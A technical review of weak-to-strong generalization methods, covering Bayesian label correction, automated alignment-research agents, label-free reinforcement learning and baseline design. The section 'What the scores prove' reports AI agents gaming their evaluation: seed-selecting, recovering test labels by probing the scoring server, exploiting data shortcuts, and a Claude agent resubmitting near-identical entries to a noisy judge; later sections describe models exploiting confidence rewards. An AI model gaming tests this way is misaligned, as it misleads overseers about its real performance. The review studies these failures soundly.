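If the strong model is overconfident, the method underestimates the supervisor's accuracy. Suppose that only 60% of the claims to which the model assigns probability 0.8 are true, and 40% of those to which it assigns 0.2. The same supervisor would then label 58% of the first group and 52% of the second "true", and the equations would give a = 0.6 and b = 0.5, as if the labels carried almost no information. After a "false" label on a claim from the first group, the method would put the probability that the claim is true at 0.76, when the right figure is 0.43. The strong model's overconfidence causes this error both by making the prior too high and by making the supervisor's labels count for too little.

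The actual method also lets the error rates vary between examples, depending on the supervisor's confidence, the strong model's average answer, how stable that answer is across prompts, and whether it matches the weak label. This can capture a supervisor that is reliable on some examples and poor on others, but it makes the estimate less certain. If the rates can differ between the two groups above, there are four unknowns and only two equations, so the result depends on the shape of the curve the method assumes.

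Next, the method fine-tunes the student on the corrected probabilities, replaces the original prior with the student's predictions, and corrects the labels again. This can count the same evidence twice, because the student has already learned from the weak labels. If the student reproduced the 2/3 from the example, applying the same "false" label again with the same error rates would lower it to 1/2. Re-estimating the error rates may offset some of this, as may the method's tempering step, which adjusts how sharp the probabilities are. It would be safer to use predictions from a model that hadn't trained on the item whose label is being corrected.

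### Transfer to other tasks and a larger model

Wen and colleagues applied two of the agents' best methods to the maths and code tasks, tuning the settings but not changing the methods. According to Anthropic, the most effective one reached a PGR of 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on code, about double the human baseline. The second reached 0.75 on maths but lowered performance on code. Wen and colleagues think this happened because the method relies on the student's zero-shot answers, which were much less accurate for code.

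Bayesian correction can make the labels worse if the strong model's answers are inaccurate. Suppose the strong model gives every program a probability of 0.8 or 0.2 of being correct, but the answer it rates more likely is right only half the time. The 70/40 supervisor is 65% accurate on balanced data, but its labels are too weak to overturn those probabilities. The corrected labels would therefore be only 50% accurate. The estimation step would not help, because it treats the strong model's answers as the truth, and the supervisor's labels would look unrelated to them.

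In a test on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training set-up, the method improved a measure of chat helpfulness by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. The method was the Bayesian one according to the technical report, although Anthropic's companion post describes it as the agents' most effective method. The strong model's preferences between replies were too weak to correct many labels. Unlike a confidently wrong prior, a prior near 0.5 lets the weak label determine the result, so training ends up close to the naive method.

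Wen and colleagues suspect that they elicited the preferences poorly. They took the model's probabilities for a single-letter answer, A or B, and didn't let it reason first. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has published a test of it. Wen and colleagues also warn that the methods that work best for a 4-billion-parameter student may not work best for larger models. For instance, approaches based on reinforcement learning or on examples in the prompt mostly failed on the small models but might do better on more capable ones.

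### What the scores prove

The agents had no gold labels, but they could submit predictions to a scoring server as often as they liked and see the PGR on the test set. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this effectively made the test set a validation set. Some agents exploited this directly. One trained models with many random seeds, used the best scorer to train the next generation, and repeated this. Others recovered test labels by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose.

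A rough calculation shows how much each trick could raise PGR. Suppose the supervisor and the ceiling are 20 points apart and the random seed moves accuracy by a standard deviation of 1 point. The best of 100 equally good runs would then have a PGR about 0.13 above the average. With 1,000 test examples, correcting one prediction adds 0.005, so recovering the five most uncertain labels, as the agents did, could add at most 0.025. Neither is nearly enough to explain a rise from 0.23 to 0.97. Starting each generation from the luckiest model of the previous one could add more, because the gains accumulate.

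Other exploits used patterns in the data. On maths, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct and ignored the weak supervisor. On code, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked, or grouped the solutions by the model that wrote them, because some models had written more correct solutions than others. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified such entries. The team used the chat task for the main search because it offered fewer shortcuts.

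Other agents have behaved similarly. *automated alignment runs are hard to study*, a post from the research group Arcadia Impact, describes a Claude agent that decided its hidden test score was mostly noise and submitted more than ten near-identical versions in a row to get a high score by chance. In another run, all the agents ended up resubmitting the same text to a noisy judge. In the most productive run, the score reached its maximum almost at once, so the agents were free to set themselves harder tests.

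The 0.94 on maths is therefore better evidence than the 0.97 on chat, because the agents didn't develop the method on maths. At least one method, then, does more than fit the chat test set. However, the researchers tuned the settings for maths too, and maths was one of the tasks with known shortcuts. Wen and colleagues recommend searching on several datasets at once and testing on entirely new ones. In a follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents work on several safety benchmarks together, and the best methods significantly reduced failures such as deception and sycophancy. That study doesn't retest the weak-to-strong methods.

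The scores also don't show how much the consistency terms contributed. Wen and colleagues say the agents usually tested their methods with parts removed, but the report gives only one PGR for each complete method. The summary on SourcePulse's *automated-w2s-research* page says the released code comes with five baselines and mentions no such tests. The baselines include naive fine-tuning, which uses only the labels, and zero-shot elicitation, which uses only the strong model's answers, but no intermediate versions of the combined methods.

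Consistency may contribute less to the PGR of 0.93 than it seems to, because another of the agents' methods reached 0.68 without a consistency objective or the strong model's prior answers. That method trains for two epochs on the half of the data where the weak supervisor is most confident, then for three epochs on all the data at half the learning rate. The human-tuned version of training on confident labels scored no higher than 0.23. The second phase may explain the difference, but so may the agents' far more extensive tuning.

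The most useful ablations of the CCS method would remove the reweighting, the evolution step, or both, while keeping the 16 seeds and the averaging over both orders. Averaging can improve accuracy whether or not the training used consistency. Removing both the reweighting and the evolution step would show how well training on the weak labels alone works with the same averaging.

### When a student corrects labels by itself

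Correcting weak labels beforehand is less useful if the student would learn to ignore the errors anyway. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, work out when a student does this through ordinary training on weak labels. In their main example, the weak supervisor is a rule that labels a film review positive if "incredible" appears more often than "horrible", negative if it appears less often, and gives no label if the counts are equal.

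A rule that labels reviews by the words "incredible" and "horrible" mislabels a favourable review that mentions a horrible villain, but correctly labels a paraphrase that calls the film "incredible" and the villain "evil". If the student treats similar texts alike, it cannot copy the error without also misclassifying such paraphrases, which would raise its training loss. But a student that only counts words can reproduce the rule exactly by putting all its weight on those two words.

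Lang and colleagues measure this link between wrong and right labels with a number c, called expansion. For any sizeable group of correctly labelled reviews that the student also gets right, the share of mislabelled reviews with a neighbour in the group must be at least c times the group's share of all correctly labelled reviews. If c is 0.8 and the student gets 90% of the correctly labelled reviews right, at least 72% of the mislabelled reviews have a neighbour that pulls the student towards the correct label.

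For one class of reviews, let α be the supervisor's error rate and D the share on which the student disagrees with the supervisor. If the student always gives neighbours the same answer and fits the weak labels well enough, the theorem gives

student's error ≤ D + α(1 − 1.5c)

The second term is negative when c is above 2/3. Students that sometimes treat neighbours differently get an extra penalty. Lang and colleagues tested the theory on IMDb film reviews with a linear classifier on top of a pretrained text model. The bounds below come from a slightly tighter version of the theorem.

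| Reviews | Supervisor's error | Expansion c | Disagreement D | Bound | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 11% | 0.85 | 12% | 5% | 4% |
| Positive | 33% | 0.50 | 29% | 37% | 35% |

The student corrected most of the errors on negative reviews but, on balance, none on positive ones. The theory predicted this difference, although the experiment covers only one dataset and one simple rule. Measuring c also requires knowing which weak labels are wrong, so someone without gold labels cannot use it to predict whether the method will work on a new task.

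The theory gives a reason to add a consistency objective. Lang and colleagues suggest choosing the student that fits the weak labels while changing its predictions as little as possible between neighbouring examples. This requires wrongly labelled examples to have correctly labelled neighbours. Swapping the order of two replies provides such neighbours only where the supervisor's preference changes with the order. If the supervisor makes the same mistake in both orders, a student can copy it and remain perfectly symmetric. Paraphrases, or other changes that lead the supervisor to label some versions correctly and others incorrectly, should be more useful.

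Lang and colleagues also object to treating weak labels as noisy readings. A rule or a weaker model with fixed settings always gives the same answer on a given example, so it is right on some examples and wrong on others. Bayesian correction can still make sense if its probabilities describe groups of similar examples, such as those where the supervisor is 60% confident. But within each group, the supervisor's errors must not correlate with the strong model's errors, or the method will count their agreement as independent confirmation.

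Later work examines which examples allow correction. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens*, Shin, Cooper and Sala (2024) argue that the student learns most from overlap points, which contain both a pattern the weak model can use and a harder one that only the strong model can. The weak model can label these examples correctly using the easy pattern, and the student can then learn the hard pattern from them. The agents found a method with a related name, Overlap Density, which scored 0.75. Wen and colleagues give it as an example of an "alien" idea. It favours examples that lie in dense regions, share a label with their neighbours, have a weak label that the student's activations can predict, and leave the supervisor moderately uncertain. The preference for predictable labels is risky because systematic errors in the weak labels are also predictable.

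Several papers explain why a student might fail to copy its supervisor even without a consistency objective. In *From Linear to Nonlinear*, Oh, Song and Yun (2025) prove that, with plentiful data, a small neural network can correct wrong labels early in training, and observe that training for too long can undo the correction. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) considers a student with the same capacity and training rule as its supervisor. In linear regression on m examples, the student's solution can vary in only m directions, so it cannot copy the supervisor completely.

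The gain can be large in such models. In *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, Oliveira and Paquette (2026) find cases where the student's error scales with the square of the supervisor's, so halving the supervisor's error would quarter the student's. Other targets or stopping times give a smaller improvement or none. In these networks, early stopping and limited capacity can provide some of the benefit expected from a consistency objective, so if an experiment changes both the training length and the objective, we can't tell which one helped.

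### Relabelling with the strong model

The strong model can write new labels instead of adjusting the weak ones. *A transfer learning framework for weak-to-strong generalization* puts a few weakly labelled examples in the strong model's prompt and has it answer the remaining questions. The examples show what kind of answer is wanted, while the strong model supplies the content.

*Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (Somerstep, Ritov et al., 2025) analyses this as a choice between hidden concepts, such as two personas the model could adopt. After reading the weak examples, the model might give the intended persona a probability of 90%. One answer in ten would then come from the other persona, however many questions the model relabelled. Under the paper's assumptions, naive training on the weak labels also leaves some error even with unlimited data.

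They also describe an idealised procedure that avoids both errors. It separates the strong model's possible concepts, uses the weak data to identify the intended one, and takes the answers from the strong model. In a small test with GPT-4o-mini, they clustered the strong model's responses and fine-tuned the model on the cluster closest to the weak responses. The model learned the persona without losing accuracy. Naive training reduced accuracy, while ordinary relabelling preserved it but only partly transferred the persona.

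Here the weak data is only needed to select among coherent alternatives that the model already has. The proof requires each weak concept to resemble its strong counterpart more than any other concept. This condition is easy to arrange with two distinct personas, but it would fail if the supervisor's mistakes made its answers resemble another concept more than the intended one. Somerstep and colleagues say the procedure may be impractical for tasks such as mathematical reasoning.

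### What a few gold labels add

Even unlimited unlabelled data may not show whether a student will improve on its supervisor. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, prove this for linear students with a small example. In it, u, z and v are independent coin flips, each worth +1 or −1. The supervisor predicts 2u + z + v. The student can represent u and z but not v, so it learns 2u + z. There are two possible truths.

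| Truth | Supervisor's mean squared error | Student's mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| u/2 + v | 3.25 | 4.25 |
| −u/2 − v | 11.25 | 8.25 |

In the first case, the student drops a correct part of the supervisor's prediction, and in the second, it drops an error. The inputs, the weak labels and the student's predictions are the same in both cases, so no test of consistency between them can distinguish the two, but a single noise-free gold label can. More generally, Li and Cai show that the number of gold labels needed to decide whether the student will help depends on how noisy those labels are and how close the decision is, not on the size of the student's representation.

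The result covers squared error and linear learning on fixed features, and all the experiments are synthetic, so it applies to fine-tuned language models only by analogy. It does help explain the automated search, in which the agents trained without gold labels but chose their methods using a score computed from gold labels. That score gave them the kind of information that unlabelled data lacks. Someone without such a score on a new task would have no comparable way to choose.

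Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, get this information from gold labels on a different dataset. They mark the weak model's answers to MMLU questions as right or wrong and train a small network to predict correctness from the weak model's activations. They then use this network to select weak labels on five other multiple-choice benchmarks. The table gives the share of gold-label training's improvement over the untrained student that each kind of selection recovered. The SGR uses the same baseline.

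| Weak labels used | OLMo2-7B | OLMo2-13B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 48% | 12% | 82% | 87% |
| Those where the weak model is confident | 47% | 18% | 82% | 83% |
| Those where two weak models agree | 67% | 39% | 71% | 75% |
| Those the trained network rates highest | 99% | 96% | 96% | 101% |

Agreement between two weak models helped the OLMo students but hurt the Qwen ones, so it was not reliable on its own. The trained network's results were statistically indistinguishable from those with gold labels in five of eight settings, better in one and worse in two. The network transferred well between multiple-choice datasets but became less accurate when the format changed, for example from multiple choice to chess puzzles. Uzunoğlu and colleagues didn't test selection by the strong model's own consistency, which would be the closest comparison with CCS.

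## Guiding label-free reinforcement learning with a small labelled set

A few gold labels can also help select which of a model's own answers to train it on, even without a weak supervisor. Most tests of this idea use reinforcement learning on maths problems. The model writes several solutions to each problem, a program extracts the final answers, and training makes solutions with higher rewards more likely. With gold labels, the reward is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if not. Label-free methods instead compute the reward from the model's own output.

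### Rewarding agreement or confidence

TTRL (test-time reinforcement learning), a widely used label-free method, gives a reward of 1 to each solution whose final answer is the most common among the samples. Other methods reward confidence, measured as low average entropy over the tokens of a solution, much like the entropy penalty in supervised training.

Suppose the correct answer to a problem is 15. The model samples eight solutions, and five of them give the wrong answer 12. A typical training step compares each solution's reward with the group's average, then makes solutions above the average more likely and those below it less likely.

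| Final answer | Solutions | Majority reward minus average | Gold reward minus average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 (wrong) | 5 | +0.375 | −0.25 |
| 15 (correct) | 2 | −0.625 | +0.75 |
| 9 (wrong) | 1 | −0.625 | −0.25 |

The majority reward pushes seven of the eight solutions in the wrong direction. It also makes the same mistake more likely next time, because the wrong answer now has a larger majority.

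He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, work out where this leads. They consider an idealised round of training in which the model fully optimises the current reward, minus a penalty of strength β for moving away from its previous state. If the majority answer starts with probability p, its new probability is

p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

With β = 1, the example develops as follows.

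| Idealised rounds | Wrong majority answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62.5% | 25.0% |
| 1 | 81.9% | 12.1% |
| 2 | 92.5% | 5.0% |
| 3 | 97.1% | 1.9% |

A real training step moves the model only part of the way toward always giving the majority answer. But He and colleagues prove that if the majority answer never changes and every step raises its probability, the model ends up giving that answer every time.

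*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes, in its theory, wrong majorities that arise by chance from those that arise because the model favours a wrong answer. Sampling more solutions helps only with the first kind. If a model gives the correct answer 55% of the time and a single wrong answer otherwise, the wrong one wins a vote of eight about 26% of the time, and larger votes make this rarer. But when the model is more likely to give the wrong answer than the correct one, larger votes make a wrong result more likely.

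### Why label-free training collapses

He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 maths problems. At first, training with majority-vote rewards matched training with gold rewards on competition problems. Later, the majority-vote reward kept rising while accuracy fell. They tried many settings for five label-free rewards, and nearly all the settings eventually made the model worse. Even the most stable ones lasted only about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data.

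A model can always increase the majority reward by varying its answers less. This helps while the majority is usually right, but does harm once the remaining disagreement is mostly on problems where the majority is wrong. When He et al. trained a model on 25 problems, one at a time, with an entropy-based reward, its top answer changed between right and wrong on only three of them. On the other 22, training only made the model more confident in its existing top answer.

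Models can also exploit confidence rewards. If the reward is for low average entropy, a model can raise it by repeating itself. Adding 100 tokens of predictable repetition to a 100-token solution with an average entropy of 0.5 brings the average down to about 0.25. Rewarding the probability of the whole solution favours short ones. At 90% per token, a 10-token solution has a probability of 35%, and a 50-token solution only 0.5%. He et al. found that entropy rewards produced repetitive text and the probability reward produced very short answers.

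Training on 128 or fewer problems stayed stable for 600 steps, while training on 512 or more led to collapse. In one test with 32 problems, the majority vote was wrong on almost all of them, yet accuracy on other competition problems still rose. He and colleagues suggest that training on so few problems changes the model only locally. A wrong vote therefore harms accuracy on its own problem, but its effect on other problems is harder to predict.

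On a small dataset, majority voting can fall well short of gold rewards. Gkountouras, Jukić and Titov (2026), in *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation*, trained and tested a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on the same 83 competition problems. Majority voting raised accuracy from 66.0% to 70.3%, while gold rewards in the same set-up gave 71.7% after 60 steps and 79.6% after 180. Their own label-free method trains the model to match the token-by-token predictions of a copy that is given a majority solution. It reached 76.5% but lowered accuracy on problems where the majority was confidently wrong.

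One way to address this is to filter out unreliable votes. *CoVerRL* (2026) does this without labels by having the model check its own majority solutions and dropping problems where most checks fail. But a model that is confidently wrong may approve its own mistakes. Gold labels provide evidence that doesn't depend on the model's own checks.

### How TraPO chooses which votes to trust

TraPO, the method by Yang and colleagues, uses problems with known answers to decide which unlabelled problems to train on.

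1. In each pass through the data, sample eight solutions to every problem.
2. Record each problem's pass rate. On a labelled problem, this is the share of solutions with the correct answer. On an unlabelled one, it is the share with the majority answer.
3. For the first several passes, train only on the labelled problems, but keep recording pass rates for both kinds.
4. Average the pass-rate histories of the labelled problems to get a reference history, and compare each unlabelled problem's history with it.
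5. Select the 10% of unlabelled problems with the most similar histories, plus any whose similarity is above a threshold Γ. Add their histories to the reference set.
6. Train on the labelled problems with gold rewards and on the selected ones with majority rewards. Repeat the selection in each later pass.

If an unlabelled problem has pass rates u₁, …, uₜ and the reference has r₁, …, rₜ, their similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two lists:

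similarity = Σ uⱼrⱼ / (√Σuⱼ² · √Σrⱼ²)

The gold labels matter most in step 3. During those passes, the model learns only from correct answers, so majority votes can't reinforce themselves. If agreement on an unlabelled problem grows meanwhile, the model may be applying something it learned from the labelled problems, which makes the majority answer more credible. Suppose the reference history is 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8.

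| Unlabelled problem | Share of solutions with the majority answer | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement grows | 0.25, 0.375, 0.625, 0.75 | 0.998 |
| Agreement stays at 5 of 8 | 0.625, 0.625, 0.625, 0.625 | 0.913 |
| Agreement shrinks | 0.75, 0.625, 0.375, 0.25 | 0.700 |

TraPO ranks the first problem highest. If enough other problems resemble it, the problem that stays at five wrong answers out of eight remains outside the top 10%. But a wrong answer can also gain support during these passes, and its history would then look the same as a correct answer's.

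By this formula, a threshold Γ of 0.5 would exclude almost nothing, because pass rates are never negative. Even the shrinking problem in the table scores 0.7. Yet raising Γ from 0.1 to 0.5 increased average accuracy from 39.4% to 42.6% in Yang and colleagues' experiments, so their code may compare histories more strictly than the published formula does.

The selection seems to find better votes. The 10% of unlabelled problems with the most similar histories had more than 40% higher accuracy than the 10% with the least similar. When Yang and colleagues fixed the share of selected problems at 30%, TraPO's choices led to 41.8% accuracy on maths, compared with 39.7% for random choices.

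### What the unlabelled problems add

To measure how much unlabelled problems help, we need to compare a combined method with training the same model on the same labelled problems alone. Beating label-free training isn't enough, because the labels might account for the whole gain. Yang and colleagues compared a combined method with labelled-only training, using Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The table gives average accuracy on six maths benchmarks and on three tests of science and general knowledge.

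| Training | Gold labels | Unlabelled problems | Maths | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 19.0% | 15.4% |
| Majority voting | 0 | 45,000 | 38.2% | 52.4% |
| Gold rewards | 1,000 | 0 | 39.4% | 52.1% |
| Gold rewards plus majority voting, no selection | 1,000 | 3,000 | 39.2% | 50.2% |
| TraPO | 1,000 | 3,000 | 42.6% | 56.1% |
| Gold rewards | 4,000 | 0 | 43.1% | 56.7% |
| TraPO | 4,000 | 12,000 | 45.6% | 59.7% |
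| Gold rewards | 45,000 | 0 | 45.5% | 57.3% |

With 1,000 labels, TraPO's use of unlabelled problems added 3.2 points on maths, about 86% of the 3.7 points that another 3,000 gold labels would have added. With 4,000 labels, the unlabelled problems added 2.5 points. The gain depended on selecting among the unlabelled problems, since majority voting on all 3,000 was slightly worse than leaving them out. The best simple mixture, which used a confidence reward instead of voting, reached only 40.0%.

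TraPO's match with training on 45,000 gold labels is less impressive because its average lead is only 0.1 points and it scored lower on two of the six maths benchmarks. The 45,000-label run also trained less on each problem. Yang and colleagues report that gold-label training took about 25 hours on 4,000 problems and 57 hours on 45,000, so the smaller set got about five times as much training time per problem. They acknowledge that longer training on a small set can beat shorter training on a large one.

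TraPO's gain also depends on the length of the labelled-only phase. If this phase lasts two passes instead of five, accuracy on maths falls from 42.6% to 39.2%, no better than using the labelled problems alone. Yang and colleagues used a validation set to choose the best checkpoint of every run, which probably also kept the worst of the label-free runs' collapse out of the reported results.

The evidence from other models is less direct. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with 1,000 labelled maths problems and 1,000 unlabelled problems from other subjects, TraPO scored 20.7% on maths, compared with 19.5% for majority voting alone and 20.2% for gold labels on all 2,000 problems. On a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the corresponding scores were 45.3%, 42.8% and 47.3%. Neither test includes a run on just the labelled problems, so the benefit of adding the unlabelled ones is unknown. Yang and colleagues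 recommend TraPO mainly for models that improve a lot from the labelled problems, because otherwise those problems are a poor guide to the unlabelled ones.

### Successors that look inside the solutions

Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2026) report in *GeoMin* that TraPO selects too few problems. On their data, 81.8% of the majority answers it selected were correct, but it found only 12.3% of the usable problems. They blame the requirement that each problem's history follow the average history, since progress on a single problem often goes up and down.

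GeoMin uses the model's activations instead. It trains on labelled problems for 100 steps and records the activations at the last token of each solution. From these it estimates the typical direction and spread for correct solutions and for incorrect ones. It accepts a majority vote if the solutions behind it lie closer to the correct group and the others lie closer to the incorrect group. This is in effect a probe that is updated on the labelled problems as the model changes. Its selections were 89.5% correct and included 88.5% of the usable problems.

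Zhu and colleagues compared the methods on Qwen3-8B-Base, with gold labels for 10% of the problems in the combined methods.

| Training | Maths | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Majority voting, no labels | 42.7% | 67.0% |
| Gold rewards plus majority voting, no selection | 43.2% | 67.8% |
| TraPO | 43.8% | 67.2% |
| GeoMin | 47.9% | 69.5% |
| Gold rewards on every problem | 46.7% | 70.0% |

TraPO beat the unselected mixture by 3.4 points on maths in its original test, but by only 0.6 here. On a 1.5-billion-parameter model it was 1.7 points worse. The two papers share several authors, so unfamiliarity with TraPO is unlikely to explain the weaker results. Its advantage probably depends on the model and the data.

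GeoMin's comparison doesn't include ordinary training on the labelled 10% alone. The closest substitute is GeoMin without its second stage, which adds unlabelled problems. This version scored about 46.2%, 1.7 points lower than the full method. If it trained only on labelled problems, most of GeoMin's 4.1-point lead over TraPO came from how it used the labels. GeoMin gives extra weight to labelled problems whose correct and incorrect solutions are hard to tell apart in the activations. The run with gold rewards on every problem doesn't appear to use this weighting, so unlabelled data alone doesn't explain GeoMin's win over that run.

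*Scaling LLM Reasoning from Minimal Labels* (Kato, Chu and colleagues, 2026) trains a separate small classifier on a few labelled examples to judge whether a solution's reasoning is valid. It discards solutions where the classifier is unsure and fine-tunes the model on the rest, without reinforcement learning. On maths problems and questions about images, this matched training on 10 to 15 times as many labels. That figure implies a comparison with label-only training on labelled sets of more than one size, which is the right kind of test. Unlike a majority vote, the classifier could in principle reject an answer that most samples share.

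These methods take the labelled set as given, but the choice of problems to label may matter too. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) picks which unlabelled problems to annotate, then trains on both the new gold labels and the model's own votes.

### When the labels are wrong

TraPO and its successors use gold labels and are tested mainly on tasks where a program can check a short final answer. Their results are therefore only indirect evidence about weak supervision, where many tasks have no short answer to vote on. A wrong label could also harm TraPO's training twice, first by rewarding the wrong solutions and then by distorting the reference history.

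The closest test of weak labels is by Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 800 maths problems after replacing some of the answers with wrong ones. If the model never produces the wrong answer itself, all its solutions get a reward of 0 and it learns nothing from that problem. If it sometimes does, training makes that answer more common.

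Their method, Online Label Refinement (OLR), trains on the given labels for about five passes. It then replaces a label with the majority answer if that answer has also won most of the earlier votes and its share is rising fast enough. Suppose the majority answer's share over five passes is 4, 4, 5, 6 and 6 out of 8. The best-fitting line rises by 0.075 per pass, above the usual threshold of 0.05, so OLR accepts the majority answer. If the share had stayed at 5 out of 8, OLR would have kept the given label.

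OLR can work because training on the correctly labelled problems also improves the model's answers to the mislabelled ones, at least early on. With half the labels wrong, the model's majority answers became more than 60% accurate before OLR replaced any labels and more than 80% accurate afterwards.

| Training, with half the labels wrong | Maths | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Majority voting, no labels | 36.9% | 57.7% |
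| Given labels, errors the model never makes | 36.1% | 57.2% |
| OLR, errors the model never makes | 44.9% | 61.0% |
| Given labels, errors the model makes | 35.5% | 49.1% |
| OLR, errors the model makes | 41.9% | 53.9% |

On maths, the combination beat both of its parts by at least 5 points. But on other subjects, majority voting alone did better than OLR when the wrong labels were errors the model makes. When 90% of the labels were wrong in this way, the benefit disappeared on maths too. OLR scored 25.1%, barely above the untrained model's 24.8%, while majority voting would still score 36.9% because it ignores the labels.

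Other studies disagree about how much damage wrong labels do. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) replaced gold answers with the model's own most common wrong answer. Qwen models tolerated up to 70% wrong labels on maths and science, but Qwen models on graph problems, and Llama models, got worse at 50%. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), five more advanced training algorithms did no better than the standard one at 50% noise, and all did much worse than training on clean labels. None of the five replaces labels with majority answers, so this doesn't contradict the OLR result.

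OLR's wrong labels also fall on randomly chosen problems. A weaker model would make most of its mistakes on hard problems, where the strong model's majority answer is less reliable too. The method's replacement labels would then be least reliable on the problems where the original labels are most often wrong. Testing this would require repeating the experiment with a smaller model's answers as the labels.

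## Which baselines a combined method has to beat

A combined method can beat naive weak-to-strong fine-tuning for reasons unrelated to combining. Its gold labels alone might have given the same score, or its prompt might be better. To rule this out, we need to compare it with simpler methods that had the same information. Most of the experiments described so far lack at least one of these baselines.

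### The same information for every method

Every method in the comparison should have access to the same information, including labels, unlabelled examples, prompts, and logical rules about which labels can occur together.

A method can benefit from gold labels without training on them, which makes their use easy to overlook. When Canavan and colleagues tested CCS, they used gold labels to choose the better sign for each probe, and took activations from the layer where CCS worked best on ordinary maths problems. Their baselines include a probe with a random direction, whose sign is chosen in the same way. If half of all random directions have an AUROC of 0.4 and half have 0.6, reversing the first half brings every random probe to 0.6. A CCS probe at 0.65 is then only slightly better than a random one.

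Logical rules can improve weak labels without any help from the strong model. Suppose a weak supervisor judges "reply A is better" and "reply B is better" separately, is right about each 70% of the time, and makes independent errors. The two judgements are consistent 58% of the time, and keeping only those pairs raises label accuracy from 70% to 84%. If a combined method uses this rule, its weak-label baseline should too. The rule doesn't always help. In the gender experiment by Wen and colleagues, the human labels were perfectly consistent but hardly better than guessing.

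| Information | How a method can benefit from it unnoticed | Simpler method that should get it too |
|---|---|---|
| Gold labels for the task | Choosing settings, a stopping point, or a probe's sign or layer | Training on those labels |
| Gold labels for another task | Learning which labels to trust | Fine-tuning the student on those labels |
| Unlabelled examples | Checking whether answers agree | Training on the student's own answers to them |
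| Logical rules | Repairing contradictions | Repairing the weak labels by the same rule |
| A better prompt | A higher score before any training | The untrained model with that prompt |

The second row applies to two methods from earlier sections. Uzunoğlu and colleagues train a network on gold labels for MMLU and use it to filter weak labels for other benchmarks. A student fine-tuned directly on those MMLU labels might also do well on the other benchmarks, so it belongs in the comparison. Lang and colleagues add a loss that uses gold labels from another dataset to teach the student when to trust its own answers. Training on this extra gold data might also elicit some of the student's knowledge directly. A good control would keep the added loss but ignore the trust estimates when choosing labels.

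The one reasonable exception is the gold labels that experimenters use to train a small model as the weak supervisor. Mallen and Belrose, for example, used 8,000 per task. Experimenters don't count these labels against the student, because the small model stands in for a person who never had them. But someone who actually plans to get weak labels from a small fine-tuned model would have the gold labels too, and could train the strong model on them directly.

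### Eight combinations of three ingredients

A combined method can draw on weak labels, gold labels and a consistency objective, and including or omitting each gives eight combinations. The table shows invented accuracies for four tasks. The full method beats weak labels alone by 10 points on every task, so a paper that reported only those two scores would make the method look equally successful on all four.

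| Ingredients | Task A | Task B | Task C | Task D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model with a good prompt) | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Weak labels | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Gold labels | 66% | 79% | 66% | 62% |
| Consistency | 79% | 66% | 64% | 55% |
| Weak and gold | 74% | 80% | 76% | 71% |
| Weak and consistency | 79% | 73% | 74% | 68% |
| Gold and consistency | 80% | 79% | 70% | 79% |
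| All three | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |

On task A, consistency reaches 79% without any labels, so the labels hardly matter. On task B, gold labels alone reach 79%. Combining gold labels, weak labels and consistency is clearly worthwhile only on task C, where the full method beats the best simpler one by 4 points. On task D, the gain comes from gold labels and consistency together, and the weak labels add one point.

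Tasks C and D also differ in how the ingredients work together. For any two ingredients, the interaction is

score with both − score with the first − score with the second + score with neither

The interaction between gold labels and consistency is 70 − 66 − 64 + 60 = 0 on task C, so their separate gains add up. On task D it is 79 − 62 − 55 + 60 = 22, the pattern to expect when a consistency objective finds the wrong concept by itself and a few gold labels redirect it. A combined method can be useful without any interaction, as on task C. Scores near 100% can hide an interaction because they leave too little room for the gains to add up.

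For the comparison to work, the "gold" row must use the same gold labels as the full method, and the "consistency" row must use the same unlabelled examples and rules. Detecting small differences also requires a large test set. If exactly one of two methods is right on 100 of 1,000 test questions, the standard error of the difference between them is about 1 point, so a lead of 4 points would be convincing but a lead of 1 point wouldn't.

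Someone with only weak labels needs just the four rows without gold labels. None of the experiments described so far reports all eight rows. The TraPO study comes fairly close for gold labels, with scores for the untrained model, 1,000 gold labels alone, majority voting alone, and both together. Its comparison favours the voting baseline, which had 45,000 unlabelled problems while the combined run had 3,000.

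The weak-label row should also include the best simple use of weak labels, which may not be naive fine-tuning. An easy alternative is to train only on the labels the supervisor is most confident about. A version of this did well in the automated-researcher project without any consistency objective. Confidence filtering is an important control for any method that reweights or filters labels, because the method's gain may come from dropping the least certain labels. A random subset of the same size is a useful second control. Uzunoğlu and colleagues used the same training recipe for every selection of labels, including a random one. Keeping the supervisor's confident labels did no better than random selection on three of their four models.

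### The untrained model with a good prompt

The "none" row is the easiest to get wrong, because a poor prompt lowers its score and makes every trained method look better. Wen and colleagues compared ICM with a carefully optimised prompt that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. But when Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues re-examined ICM in January 2026, they found that the prompts in its code ended with an unnecessary space.

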